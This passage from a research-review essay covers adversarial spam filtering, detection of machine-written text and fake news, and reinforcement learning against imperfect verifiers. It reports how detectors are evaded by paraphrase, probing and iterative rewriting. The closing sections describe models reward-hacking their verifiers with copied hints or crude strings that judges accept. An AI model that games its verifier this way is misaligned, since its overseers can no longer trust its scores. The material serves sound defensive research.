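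Dalvi and colleagues built a filter that anticipates this behavior. When a message looks innocent, the filter works backwards to see whether it is what a spammer would have produced by making the cheapest edits to some likely piece of spam. They tested it on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. In one version of the test, the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words, and in another it could replace up to 20 words with synonyms. With the penalty for a false alarm set at ten times the penalty for a miss, the results were:

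| Filter | Spam | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unaltered | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Padded | 481 | 2 |
| Anticipating | Padded | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Anticipating | Synonyms | 164 | 1 |

Padding got every spam message past the ordinary filter, and a filter that anticipated the padding undid all of the damage. But that filter knew the spammer's costs and methods exactly. It assumed that the spammer would disguise a message whenever the costs allowed it, so its formula would have let the same message through undisguised. That assumption also helps explain the lack of false alarms, because legitimate emails that looked like undisguised spam got through too.

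When the researchers repeated the padding game for many rounds, it never settled. The spammer used the most innocent words until the filter learned to associate them with spam, then dropped them, and the filter began to rate them as innocent again. The anticipating filter's results alternated between two levels, but it did better than an ordinary filter in every round.

### The filter moves first

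An email provider must deploy a filter before spammers can react to it. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower sees it and responds. The provider's best filter is the one that makes the fewest serious errors after the spammer's best response, and it may not be the most accurate filter on existing mail.

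For example, suppose a filter that judges messages by their wording has a 3% error rate on last month's mail, and one that judges them by the sending server's record has an 8% error rate. If a spammer can change the wording for 2 units and the server for 10, and delivery is worth 5, the provider should choose the server filter despite its higher error rate. Spammers would soon make the wording filter useless by rewording their messages, but they couldn't profit by changing servers.

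Some earlier models had both players choose at the same time and looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player would gain by changing alone. Brückner and Scheffer point out that the equilibrium strategy offers the filter no guarantee if the spammer can test the filter before sending, or doesn't play the equilibrium strategy. They also reject the assumption that spammers want to harm the filter as much as possible. Spammers want to make money, and a filter designed for pure malice can be too pessimistic.

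The filters were trained on small samples of old email from four collections and tested on later messages. Where differences were statistically significant, the best leader–follower filter beat a standard support vector machine 69 times and lost 6 times. Against a filter based on simultaneous moves, it won 16 times and lost 14. So most of the benefit came from expecting the spammer to react at all, and the order of moves made little difference in these tests. The advantage over standard filters was small on a collection that covered only about three months, and it shrank as the filters got more training data.

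The simulated spammer edited much less when the penalty for editing was higher. At the lowest penalty, the model predicted about 32 added or deleted words per spam message, and at 256 times that penalty it predicted fewer than two.

### Probing a filter from outside

In both models, the spammer can see how the filter works. In practice, a spammer may only have a test account and see which messages arrive. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) showed that this can be enough to get spam past the filter.

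In one experiment, two filters were trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate, and each was set to block 10% of legitimate email. A program started with one spam message that the filter blocked and one legitimate message that it accepted. The program gradually changed the legitimate message to make it more like the spam, keeping only the changes that the filter still accepted. It ended with a message that was close to the original spam but could get through the filter.

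Lowd and Meek proved that this method never needs more than twice the minimum number of changes against a filter that adds up word scores. In the experiments, it came within 17% of the minimum at least half the time. The typical message needed between 10 and 34 changed words, depending on the filter and the list of words the program could use. The typical number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000. The program couldn't find a starting point in 16% of attempts on one filter and 28% on the other.

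The program could get past the filter without working out its whole boundary between spam and legitimate email. Lowd and Meek proved that even finding out which words matter can be computationally intractable, but a spammer needs only one easy way past the filter. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* later extended the result to a broader class of filters. Keeping a filter secret therefore gives limited protection.

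Still, an email provider may notice thousands of odd messages going to one account, and it can retrain the filter before the spammer finishes. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge of today's filter would still be useful tomorrow. But a persuader with its own copy of a fact-checker can make 9,000 queries in private, and the copy won't change.

### Still nearly half of all email

Filters haven't made spammers give up. ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*, from about 2017, quotes a Google manager who put spam at 50–70% of the messages Gmail received. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* puts it at 45% of email worldwide in 2025, down from about 47% in 2024, though it rose to 49% in the last quarter. Google and Kaspersky see different mail, which may explain part of the fall since 2017.

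Filters have kept users from seeing most spam. Google claimed to block 99.9% of it in about 2017, and Google's *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025) gives "more than 99.9%" for phishing and malware. Spammers and filters could both have improved a lot while the rate stayed about the same, as in the experiments on competitive evolution. Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, so even a 0.1% miss rate would let through about 14 million a day, spread across billions of users.

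These are Google's own figures, and they don't include the rate of false alarms. They also can't include spam that neither Google nor its users recognised. Google says users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year before. That is more direct evidence that fewer are reaching people, although people don't report scams they still believe.

AI-written phishing looks harder to filter. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites research in which rewording phishing emails with a language model substantially lowered detection by three widely used filters, Gmail's, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that its AI-generated phishing emails were closer in content to legitimate mail than older phishing was, which is a likely reason for the lower detection.

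Language models can also filter email. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), models including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 detected phishing with over 90% accuracy, but remained vulnerable to polished text, other languages and instructions hidden in the email. This figure isn't comparable with Gmail's 99.9%, because Gmail's traffic includes a lot of crude spam and Gmail can also use information about the sender.

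### Words are cheap to change, reputations less so

Providers use both content analysis and sender checks and don't publish results for each alone, so it is hard to say how much each contributes to the filters' success. The best evidence on content analysis is the extra spam that Google's newer models caught, since Gmail already had its other defences.

The figures on authentication are bigger but harder to interpret. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received fell by 75% after Google began requiring some form of authentication. In February 2024, Google set stricter rules for anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google's figure of 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages that year. These figures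 don't show how much spam was stopped, because the count also falls when an honest newsletter starts signing its mail. Authentication only identifies the domain that sent a message, so spammers can also reduce the count by signing mail from domains they own.

The main benefit of sender checks is that they let filters rely on a sender's reputation. If anyone can forge a bank's address, the bank's good record doesn't help a filter. Once forgery is hard, a spammer needs a domain with a good record of its own, which takes more time and money than rewording a message. In terms of Dalvi and colleagues' game, the spammer must now acquire a new identity to pass the sender checks, as well as edit the message to pass the content filter.

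Spammers have responded by getting trusted companies to send their mail. Kaspersky describes scams delivered as genuine notifications from Google Forms, Google Calendar and OpenAI's platform. Most spam filters accept the Google Forms messages as authentic, and technically they are, so only their content can show that they are scams. Other scammers replaced disguised text with QR codes or moved outside email. The *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* (2026), from the industry group APWG, lists social media and text messages among the channels through which scams surged in 2025.

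Blocking hurts ordinary spammers because they earn little per message. Suppose one delivered message in 100,000 leads to a $50 sale. If a filter blocks 99.9% of the spam, only 1,000 of every million messages get through, and they earn an average of 50 cents in total. The spammer loses money if sending a million messages costs more than that.

Personalised phishing has different economics. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated phishing emails on about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. Language models running on the researchers' own machines wrote some of the emails using public information about each recipient, at about $0.03 per email. People clicked on 10.0% of these, compared with 3.9% of generic emails and 24.2% of emails personalised by humans.

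Even if a filter blocked 99.9% of the AI-personalised emails, the attacker would pay $30 per delivered email, or $300 per click. That could be a bargain if the click gives access to a company's accounts. The filter would probably do worse than 99.9%, because each email is different and the attacker doesn't need to send many. Czybik and colleagues cite Barracuda's estimate that personalised phishing makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches.

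### Why false claims are harder than spam

Spam filters get a steady supply of ground truth from the millions of people who mark messages as spam or move them out of the spam folder, often within minutes of their arrival. Google says its language model reviews 1,000 times more of these reports each day than before. Feedback on false claims is much slower, because a fact-check may take days and some claims stay unresolved for years.

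The recipient also largely decides what counts as spam. A shop's newsletter is spam to somebody who doesn't want it, and a filter that learns their preferences is working as intended. Even so, the volunteers who labelled the Hotmail messages were inconsistent enough to inflate the filters' apparent error rates. Preferences are a much worse guide to whether a claim is true. The people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were poor at sensing when a persuader had made things up, so a fact-checker trained on reader reports would learn what readers find hard to believe.

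Phishing is a closer comparison, because the recipient can mistake a phishing email for a legitimate one. But the central lie in a phishing email is usually about who sent it, and authentication can expose that directly. It can't expose a false claim from a real politician or newspaper.

False alarms are also less of a problem for spam filters, because nearly half of email is spam. If the 95%-accurate program checked email instead of social media posts, about 94% of its flags would be right, rather than 16%.

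Finally, spammers need volume, which gives a filter many similar messages to learn from, so Dalvi and colleagues could treat one missed message as relatively insignificant. But a persuader may need only one success. At Czybik and colleagues' price of $0.03 per email, 1,000 versions of a false story would cost $30. If a fact-checker had an independent 99.9% chance of catching each version, the chance that at least one got through would still be 63%. Readers who believed that version could share it from their own accounts, which have good reputations and cost the persuader nothing.

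## Detectors trained against the writers of fake news

Researchers have used one language model to write fake news and another to catch it, an approach similar to how email providers retrain their filters on whatever spammers are sending. The earliest detectors of this kind looked for signs that a machine had written the text and didn't check any facts.

### Recognising machine-written text

In 2019, Rowan Zellers and colleagues built the news-writing model Grover, and then turned the same model into a detector. This detector distinguished Grover's articles from human-written ones with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detector they tested. They concluded that the best defence against a model that writes fake news was a detector built from the same model.

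A defender doesn't always have a copy of the model that generated the fake news, and Grover, one such generator, had not been trained to evade the detector. RADAR, which Xiaomeng Hu, Pin-Yu Chen and Tsung-Yi Ho introduced in 2023, trained a paraphraser and a detector against each other. The paraphraser rewrites machine-written text and earns more reward the more human the detector rates the result. The detector then trains on the new paraphrases alongside human writing, and the process repeats. The finished detector was better than earlier ones at identifying machine-written text that had been paraphrased.

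This training can help only while AI text still differs detectably from human text. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew its detector because it could not reliably tell the two apart. A watermark would deliberately create a difference, but only in text from models that add one. *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World* (2024) points out that capable open models now run on ordinary hardware, where their developers can't monitor how people use them.

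### A ceiling on detection

In 2023, Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit on how well any detector can do:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that the detector ranks a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human-written one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

TV is the total variation distance between human and machine writing. A rule for picking out texts, such as "contains a semicolon", picks some share of machine texts and some share of human texts. TV is the largest gap between those two shares that any rule could produce. It is 0 if the machine writes exactly as people do, and 1 if some rule separates the two perfectly.

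If TV is 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A detector with a cutoff is a rule for picking out texts, so the share of machine texts it flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most 20 percentage points. For example, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of human texts can catch at most 25% of machine texts. Averaging this maximum catch rate, capped at 100%, over all possible false-alarm rates gives the formula.

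Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied that a detector doesn't have to decide from a single text. Suppose the best available rule flags 60% of machine posts and 40% of human ones, which makes it too unreliable to judge a single post. If a detector applies the rule to 100 posts from each account and flags the account when more than half look machine-written, it will catch about 97% of machine accounts and wrongly flag fewer than 2% of human ones. This assumes that errors on different posts are independent and that each account's posts are either all machine-written or all human-written. A persuader can undermine the method by mixing in human posts or by spreading its own posts across many accounts.

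### From one post to a whole campaign

Trokhymovych and colleagues tested this on social media. They collected 73,521 real messages by 6,326 people on Reddit and Telegram, in 17 languages. A language model then imitated each person by writing replies that the person might have posted. The model received a short profile of the person and the conversation so far. In half of the cases, it also received the person's earlier replies in similar conversations. The researchers trained detectors to tell the imitations from the real messages.

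FastDetectGPT, a general-purpose detector that needs no training, scored an AUROC of 0.681 on these posts, almost exactly the limit for a TV of 0.2. But the best of the newly trained detectors scored 0.969 on the same posts. By the formula, that score requires a TV of at least 0.75, so FastDetectGPT was missing detectable differences. A poor score from one detector is therefore weak evidence that machine text has become undetectable.

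The trained detectors did much worse on writers they had not trained on. On posts from real Twitter bots, their AUROC fell to about 0.72. Detectors trained on other people's datasets fell further. One scored 0.999 on its own dataset and 0.620 on the bots, and another went from 0.974 to 0.582. Most of those datasets contain machine rewrites of existing text, whereas the bots, like the imitations, reply to conversations. More realistic training material evidently helps against an unfamiliar writer, but most of what a detector learns is still specific to the writers it trained on.

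Combining posts made up for much of this. When Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of all of an account's posts, their best detector's AUROC on the Twitter bots rose from 0.720 to 0.989. Twenty posts per account were enough for about 0.97. However, these bots were easy to catch. They posted before AI writing reached its current quality, and they are in the dataset because their own messages revealed that they were bots.

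Text from better AI writers is harder to detect. FastDetectGPT's score fell from 0.737 to 0.629 when the imitator had 235 billion parameters rather than 8 billion. The best trained detector's score fell only from 0.978 to 0.961, but it had trained on text from both models. Giving the imitator earlier replies by the person it was imitating lowered that detector's score from 0.986 to 0.953. Trokhymovych and colleagues expect that detectors will need regular retraining on the output of newer models.

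The researchers don't give a false-alarm rate for honest users, but they warn that the detectors can mistake real people for bots and say that nobody should use them to ban accounts automatically. These mistakes would probably affect some groups more than others. The trained detectors scored between 0.70 and 0.73 in Chinese and more than 0.9 in every other language, so a platform that used one cutoff for all languages could make many more mistakes about its Chinese-speaking users.

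Detectors can also ignore authorship and look for accounts that push the same message. *TeleTwin* (2026) simulated influence campaigns on Telegram. Searching for identical posts found copy-and-paste campaigns perfectly, but did no better than chance once a language model gave each channel its own paraphrase. Looking for simultaneous posts or shared links also failed when the campaign staggered its posts or dropped the link. Comparing the meaning of posts worked much better. At a setting that caught 80% of campaign channels, it flagged at most 0.3% of honest ones.

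That false-alarm rate is low, but campaigns are rare. If one channel in 1,000 belonged to a campaign, about one flag in five would be correct. The result also depends on each channel pushing the story four times a day, and detection got worse when campaigns slowed down. A persuader could therefore evade the detector by posting less often, but it would reach fewer people.

In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) ran a detector of AI text on single messages and then added up the results by user, period and topic. This recovered the artificial campaigns that Grimme had planted in real data. In posts about the 2024 US presidential election, the method also found growing amounts of AI-written content and coordinated activity. That result is harder to check, because real posts have no labels showing whether AI wrote them or whether they were coordinated.

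None of these methods tests whether a post is true, which Schuster and colleagues' experiment with Grover showed to be a separate problem. Human and machine writing also become harder to tell apart as models improve, but better writing doesn't make a false claim true. A detector that can find the real unemployment figure can still use it to check the post that wrongly claims six percent, however natural that post sounds.

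### A writer and a detector that both adapt

*A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection* presents SALF, a system in which a fake news generator and a detector both learn by revising their prompts. The detector judges whether a story is true rather than who wrote it.

In each round, the writer model, DeepSeek V3, rewrites a fake story. Two teams of debaters, running on the smaller GPT-4o mini, then argue over whether the story is true. They make opening statements, question and rebut each other, and give closing statements. A judge model reads the transcript and labels the story true or fake.

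Next, a language model reads the debate and writes a critique of the story, noting which mistakes the debaters exposed. Another prompt turns the critique into advice for the writer, and a third uses the advice to revise the writer's instructions. The researchers compare the critique to the error measured in ordinary training, and the advice to the adjustment calculated from that error. The writer then tries again. Its score weights fooling the judge and keeping the story's original meaning equally, because otherwise the writer could score well by making the story true.

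The detector's prompts change only after it misses a fake. The program then adds the tactics from the writer's instructions to the instructions of the team that argues the news is fake. The process stops when neither side is improving noticeably.

One round of this cut the average F1 on fake stories of five established detectors by 53.4% on Chinese posts from the social network Weibo and by 34.2% on English celebrity gossip, in relative terms. The researchers had not updated these detectors. The falls varied widely between them. DeepSeek V3, prompted to act as a detector, fell from 0.723 to 0.112 on the Chinese posts, even though it had done the rewriting itself. ENDEF, a small model trained to detect fake news, only fell from 0.611 to 0.587 on the English stories. In both languages, the general-purpose models with a simple prompt did worst.

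Some of the damage may come from changes to the claims. In one example, the original story says that Kanye West "had another outburst" in Paris that pushed Kim Kardashian over the edge, while the rewritten story says that his behavior "reportedly caused tension". Human evaluators agreed that 98% of the rewritten stories kept their original meaning, but this one makes a weaker claim than the original. A detector might reasonably be less sure that the weaker claim is false, as with the vague claims in Leite and colleagues' experiment.

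People also found the rewritten stories harder to spot. On the gossip stories, their F1 on fakes fell from 0.615 to 0.214, but the size of that fall is unreliable. The researchers describe a test with 100 fake and 100 real stories, and on such a test the 81.2% accuracy they report for the original stories would require an F1 of at least 0.77. The earlier scores probably come from a different mix of stories. On the Chinese posts, where the scores are consistent with an even mix, F1 fell from 0.708 to 0.507.

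### Whether SALF's detector improved

The detector's first update raised its F1 on the rewritten fakes by 7.3 points in Chinese and 7.7 in English. This is the most important result for judging whether a co-trained verifier can keep pace, but it is much weaker than it looks.

The researchers tested the update only on fake stories, so accuracy is the share of fakes caught. It rose from 16.5% to 21.7% in Chinese and from 44.9% to 53.4% in English. F1 adds no information because a test without real stories can't produce false alarms, and a detector that called every story fake would have had a perfect F1 of 1.

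The update could also increase false alarms, because it strengthens only the team that argues "fake", by giving it a list of suspicious tactics. Those tactics include measured language, proper attribution and a professional tone, which are also features of honest journalism. Some or all of the gain could come from the detector becoming more suspicious of everything, as the assistant did when Kanaan and colleagues warned it about misinformation. A simple test on real stories would settle this.

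The program also gave the detector tactics taken directly from its opponent's prompt. A real detector would not get this help, because a platform sees the stories a propagandist publishes but not the instructions behind them. Even with this help, the updated detector missed 78% of the Chinese fakes and 47% of the English ones.

The miss rate was high partly because the debaters could not look anything up. They had to judge celebrity gossip using only the story and what GPT-4o mini had learned in training. The writer only had to remove contradictions and odd phrasing, which the debaters pointed out. The researchers name retrieval as the next thing to add.

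The writer gained less from a second round of training. On the Chinese fakes, the F1 of ARG, one of the five established detectors, fell from 0.764 to 0.552 in the first round and to 0.516 in the second. In English it fell from 0.656 to 0.565 and then to 0.504. The researchers conclude that the process is close to settling down. That seems fair for the Chinese posts, but in English the second fall was two-thirds as large as the first. ARG was also frozen throughout. To test whether the detector in training was keeping pace, the researchers would have had to update it again after the second round and compare its errors with those after the first.

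### Six rounds against a detector that searches

In *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024) gave the detector evidence. They started with 431 NBC News stories from the first two weeks of March 2024, too recent to be in the models' training data, and had GPT-4o introduce believable factual errors into them.

In each round, GPT-4o wrote eight altered versions of a story. A filter discarded any that didn't contradict the original or that changed too much of the text. The detector, also GPT-4o, read five related articles from a collection of 811,000 and rated how plausible each version was. The program kept the version with the highest rating and gave the writer the detector's reasons, so that in the next round the writer could avoid whatever had looked wrong.

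One story reported low turnout in Iran's first parliamentary election since the protests over the death of Mahsa Amini. The writer first moved the election to Saudi Arabia. The detector rated this version about 2 out of 10, noting that Saudi Arabia has no elected parliament. In the third round, the story was back in Iran but attributed the protests to fuel prices, and it scored 3.5. By the fifth round, it attributed them to local policies and a building collapse in the city of Abadan, and it scored 9.2. A building did collapse in Abadan in 2022 and set off protests, which may be why this version seemed so plausible.

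The first row below uses the detector and article collection that the writer trained against. Each number is the percent chance that the detector rated a random true story above a random fake one.

| GPT-4o's evidence | First fakes | Fakes after six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| News collection | 82.4 | 64.9 |
| Google search | 93.1 | 86.1 |
| None | 58.5 | 48.8 |

Without evidence, the detector was close to guessing from the start. It also gave low ratings to some true stories, such as one about Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s presidential campaign. With evidence, its average rating for true stories rose from 7.8 to 9.3. So evidence can reduce false alarms as well as misses, at least when nobody has reworded the true stories. But evidence also raised the ratings of fakes, because a fake that stays close to real events matches much of what the search finds.

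Google was better than the news collection by about 11 points on the first fakes and by 21 points after six rounds. Part of what the writer had learned seems to have been specific to the collection it trained against. This suggests that anyone who runs a fact-checker would benefit from keeping a second source of evidence that opponents can't test against and using it to recheck claims that passed.

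The detector's explanations also helped the writer, and explanations based on retrieved evidence helped it more. After six rounds, the detector's score had fallen to 64.9 when the writer received reasons based on retrieved evidence, and to 71.4 when the reasons came from a detector without evidence. He and colleagues exploited a fact-checker's reasons in a similar way when they planted evidence.

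The most encouraging result is that human checkers with access to Google correctly classified 99% of a sample of 100 final-round stories. The writer had made the errors much harder for GPT-4o to notice, but people could still find evidence against them. Sadasivan's limit doesn't apply in the same way to a reader who can check a text's claims against outside evidence.

Chen and colleagues never retrained the detector, so their experiment shows how far a persuader can get in six rounds against a fixed detector, but not which would win if both adapted. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and better ones might notice more of the errors. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step before giving a score improved its performance slightly when it had Google's results (from 84.7 to 86.2) and not at all without them. Better reasoning will probably help most in a detector that also has good evidence.

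### Training on persuasion tactics

Evidence about new events arrives slowly. Some researchers therefore want detectors to learn how misinformation persuades, since the tactics may stay the same when the topics change.

In *FakeSpotter*, Spitale and Germani (2026) built a detector on this idea. GPT-4o mini reads a text three times and scores it from 0 to 1 on 19 features, including emotional language, a secretive enemy, appeals to what is natural, and claims that no evidence could disprove. A simple statistical model then combines the features that differed most between true and false training texts into a risk score from 0 to 100. Readers can see which features raised the score, which is more useful than a verdict alone.

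FakeSpotter's F1 on texts it had not trained on, averaged over true and false texts, was 0.788 for short texts and 0.793 for long ones. Those scores are respectable for a cheap method that doesn't look anything up. But the test had only 153 texts, chosen at random from the same collection as the training set, so the same topics could appear in both. Testing whether the tactics carry over to new topics would require leaving whole topics out of training. Also, one of the 19 features is GPT-4o mini's overall judgment of whether the text is misleading, so the scores may partly reflect that model's knowledge of the facts.

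The false claims that fact-checkers choose do contain patterns of this kind. Chen and colleagues found that models given no evidence got better over the years at spotting false claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, even for claims made after the models' training data ended. The recent false claims were more sensational. A writer that adapts can remove such patterns, as SALF's did when it toned down the story about Kanye West.

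In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the persuasion tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, and sorted the tactics into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of claims. Conspiracy theories tended to appear alongside fear and made-up information in each of the 15 most common languages. Because fact-checkers mostly review false claims, these counts don't show how often the same tactics appear in true claims.

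The researchers turned their findings into a briefing, which they gave to both models and people. It described the tactics and ended with a reminder that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false. On a scale of 1 to 7, readers then rated how believable they found a set of claims about recent events. GPT-4o had written the false claims. The researchers measured success by the gap between the average ratings of true and false claims.

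GPT-4o mini rated claims while playing 50 different Americans, and the gap between its ratings of true and false claims grew from 0.77 points to 2.06. It rated true claims higher than before and false ones lower, so it wasn't simply rating everything lower.

The reminder mattered a great deal for another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. With information about the tactics but no reminder, its gap shrank from 0.88 to 0.44, because its trust in true claims fell while its trust in false claims did not. With the reminder, the gap grew to 1.96. The first result resembles what happened to RoBERTa in Leite and colleagues' experiment, where persuasive wording made it reject true claims. A single instruction to separate the wording from the facts may be an easy remedy, at least for models that can follow instructions.

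The results for people were weaker. Among 749 American adults, the full briefing increased the gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). The increase was 0.42 points for claims on unfamiliar topics, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.80, and close to zero for familiar ones. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, which makes the result less likely to be a fluke. But participants rated their familiarity after the briefing, which could have influenced the ratings, and 85% of those who had to learn the tactics finished the experiment, compared with 92% of the rest. The briefing didn't reduce belief in true claims, so it seems harmless, and it may help slightly when people know little about a topic.

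Guo and colleagues also gave the playbook to an attacker, GPT-4o, which wrote 2,000 false claims, some with guidance on which tactics to combine. When simulated readers had no briefing, the guidance raised the average believability rating from 2.68 to 2.94. Briefing the readers more than cancelled this increase, lowering the rating of the most believable group of claims to 0.32 points below that of unguided claims with unbriefed readers. The test included no true claims, so it can't show how much of the drop came from readers becoming more suspicious of all claims.

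The attacker in this test used more of the tactics that the briefing describes, and it never saw the verdicts. A persuader trained against a briefed reader would learn to use fewer of these tactics. How much less persuasive that would make it depends on how important the tactics are. If fear and conspiracy are what make false claims convincing, a detector that forces the writer to drop them weakens those claims, just as a spam filter weakens spam by forcing spammers to mangle their messages. But a persuader that relied on many specific claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues' models did, could write like a dull encyclopedia article and leave a tactics detector very little to find.

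## Training a model against an imperfect verifier

The writer that faced GPT-4o and its news collection had six rounds to improve its fakes. Reinforcement learning can give a model hundreds of rounds and tens of thousands of verdicts, so the model can find verifier errors that an ordinary accuracy test misses. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained small models against two related verifiers of mathematics answers, one 97.9% accurate on a fixed test and the other 93.3%. On hard problems, the models learned to exploit the more accurate verifier in all three runs, but the less accurate verifier in only one run.

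### How a rare error takes over

Training shifts a model towards whatever the verifier rates most highly, even if the model rarely writes it at first. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the verifier gives each correct answer a reward of 1. The model makes ordinary mistakes on another 39.9%, which earn 0. On the remaining 0.1%, it gives a wrong answer containing a phrase that the verifier overrates, and each of these answers earns 1.2. The verifier therefore scores 99.9% of the model's answers correctly.

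If training found the best possible trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the original model, each output x would end up with this share:

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(βR(x))

Here p₀(x) is the output's original share, R(x) is its reward, and β is the weight training gives to reward relative to the Kullback–Leibler distance from the original model. The symbol ∝ means the shares are scaled to add up to 100%.

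| β | Correct answers | Exploit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.1% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 1.00 |
| 20 | 92% | 8% | 1.02 |
| 30 | 60% | 40% | 1.08 |
| 40 | 17% | 83% | 1.17 |

At β = 10 the training appears very successful. By β = 30 the model is no more accurate than at the start, and by β = 40 it is much less accurate. The reward rises steadily throughout, so tracking it alone would not show the decline.

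The exploit becomes as common as correct answers at about β = 32. Making it ten times rarer at the start would delay this only to about β = 43, while cutting its reward from 1.2 to 1.1 would delay it to β = 64. If the exploit earned exactly 1, the same as a correct answer, correct answers would remain 600 times as common at any β.

A verifier that only accepts or rejects can also encourage reward hacking if it wrongly rejects some correct answers. No wrong answer can earn more than 1, but correct answers can average less than 1. If the verifier always accepts the exploit and wrongly rejects 20% of correct answers, the exploit earns an average reward of 1 and correct answers earn 0.8, which is the same gap as before.

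The formula describes an idealised optimum. A real training run may stop before a rare exploit dominates the model's outputs, or may never produce the exploit. A real model also can't adjust each output separately, because the same weights produce all of them.

Still, real training can follow the same rise and fall. In the 2023 experiment in which true reward rose and then declined, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton treated a large reward model's ratings as the truth and trained smaller reward models to imitate them. When they optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models, its score from that reward model kept rising after its score from the large one had begun to fall. Bigger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

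Human evaluators have similar weaknesses. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human feedback and then gave people a few minutes to judge the models' answers. Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% in reading comprehension and 18% in programming.

### Exploits that earn no more than correct answers

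An exploit can spread even when it earns the same reward as a correct answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* describes an experiment in which a model with half a billion parameters had to replace the digits in a sequence according to some rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint in which only the last two digits were correct, so the model could pass by copying it.

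The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the verifier would reject. According to the formula, two kinds of output that start out equally common and earn the same reward stay equally common. But after 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, and only 2.2% were correct.

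The paper attributes this growth to two effects. First, an update that raises the probability of correct answers relative to rejected ones can raise the probability of exploits even more, because the same weights produce all three. Here, copying was presumably easier to learn than applying the rules. Second, as exploits become a larger share of the accepted answers, they contribute more to each update, which can speed up their growth.

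How common the exploit is at the start can therefore determine whether training improves correctness. In a simpler simulation, correctness improved throughout when exploits initially made up 10% of accepted outputs. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the beginning.

### What audits can correct

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that developers can't, in general, detect exploits from training records that contain no information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts. If the verifier accepts 100 answers, the records look the same whether all 100 were correct or 40 were exploits, so an automatic monitor is equally likely to raise an alarm in either case. For the same reason, no correction based only on these records can guarantee fewer exploits without also risking fewer correct answers. This includes the common precaution of keeping the model close to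 its starting point.

An audit supplies the missing information, which is the true label of an accepted answer. The paper's method pushes the model away from the errors that audits find, but first removes any part of the push that would change how fast the overall acceptance rate is growing. The aim is for the model to replace exploits with correct answers rather than with answers the verifier rejects.

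This worked very well in the digit task. The trained model was right 97.2% of the time when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter of them.

A quarter was probably enough because the task had one obvious exploit, so catching some copied hints taught the model to avoid the rest. A persuader with hundreds of different tricks would be harder to correct. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the audits cover every exploit the model uses and that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. Mistakes in the audits would also weaken the correction.

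Audits can be affordable when the truth is easy to find. A run of 300 steps with 256 outputs per step produces 76,800 outputs. If the verifier accepts half of them, auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs takes 9,600 checks, or 800 hours at five minutes each. An AI developer could easily pay for that, but many public claims take far longer than five minutes to settle.

### Predicting the first loophole

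Audits would take less work if developers knew which exploits to expect. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 tricks for getting a judge to accept an answer to a mathematics problem without solving the problem. Some are very crude, such as answering with a single "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. Capable models can still accept such answers. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a judge released in 2026, accepted "{" on 85% of problems, though it accepted almost none of the other tricks.

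A trick can spread only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues call the combination exposure:

exposure = outputs per step × share of outputs using the trick × chance that the judge accepts it

If a model produces 256 outputs per training step, a trick that appears in 2% of them and that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A trick that appears in only 0.5% of outputs earns about 1.2, even though the judge accepts it 90% of the time. The model should therefore exploit the more common trick first.

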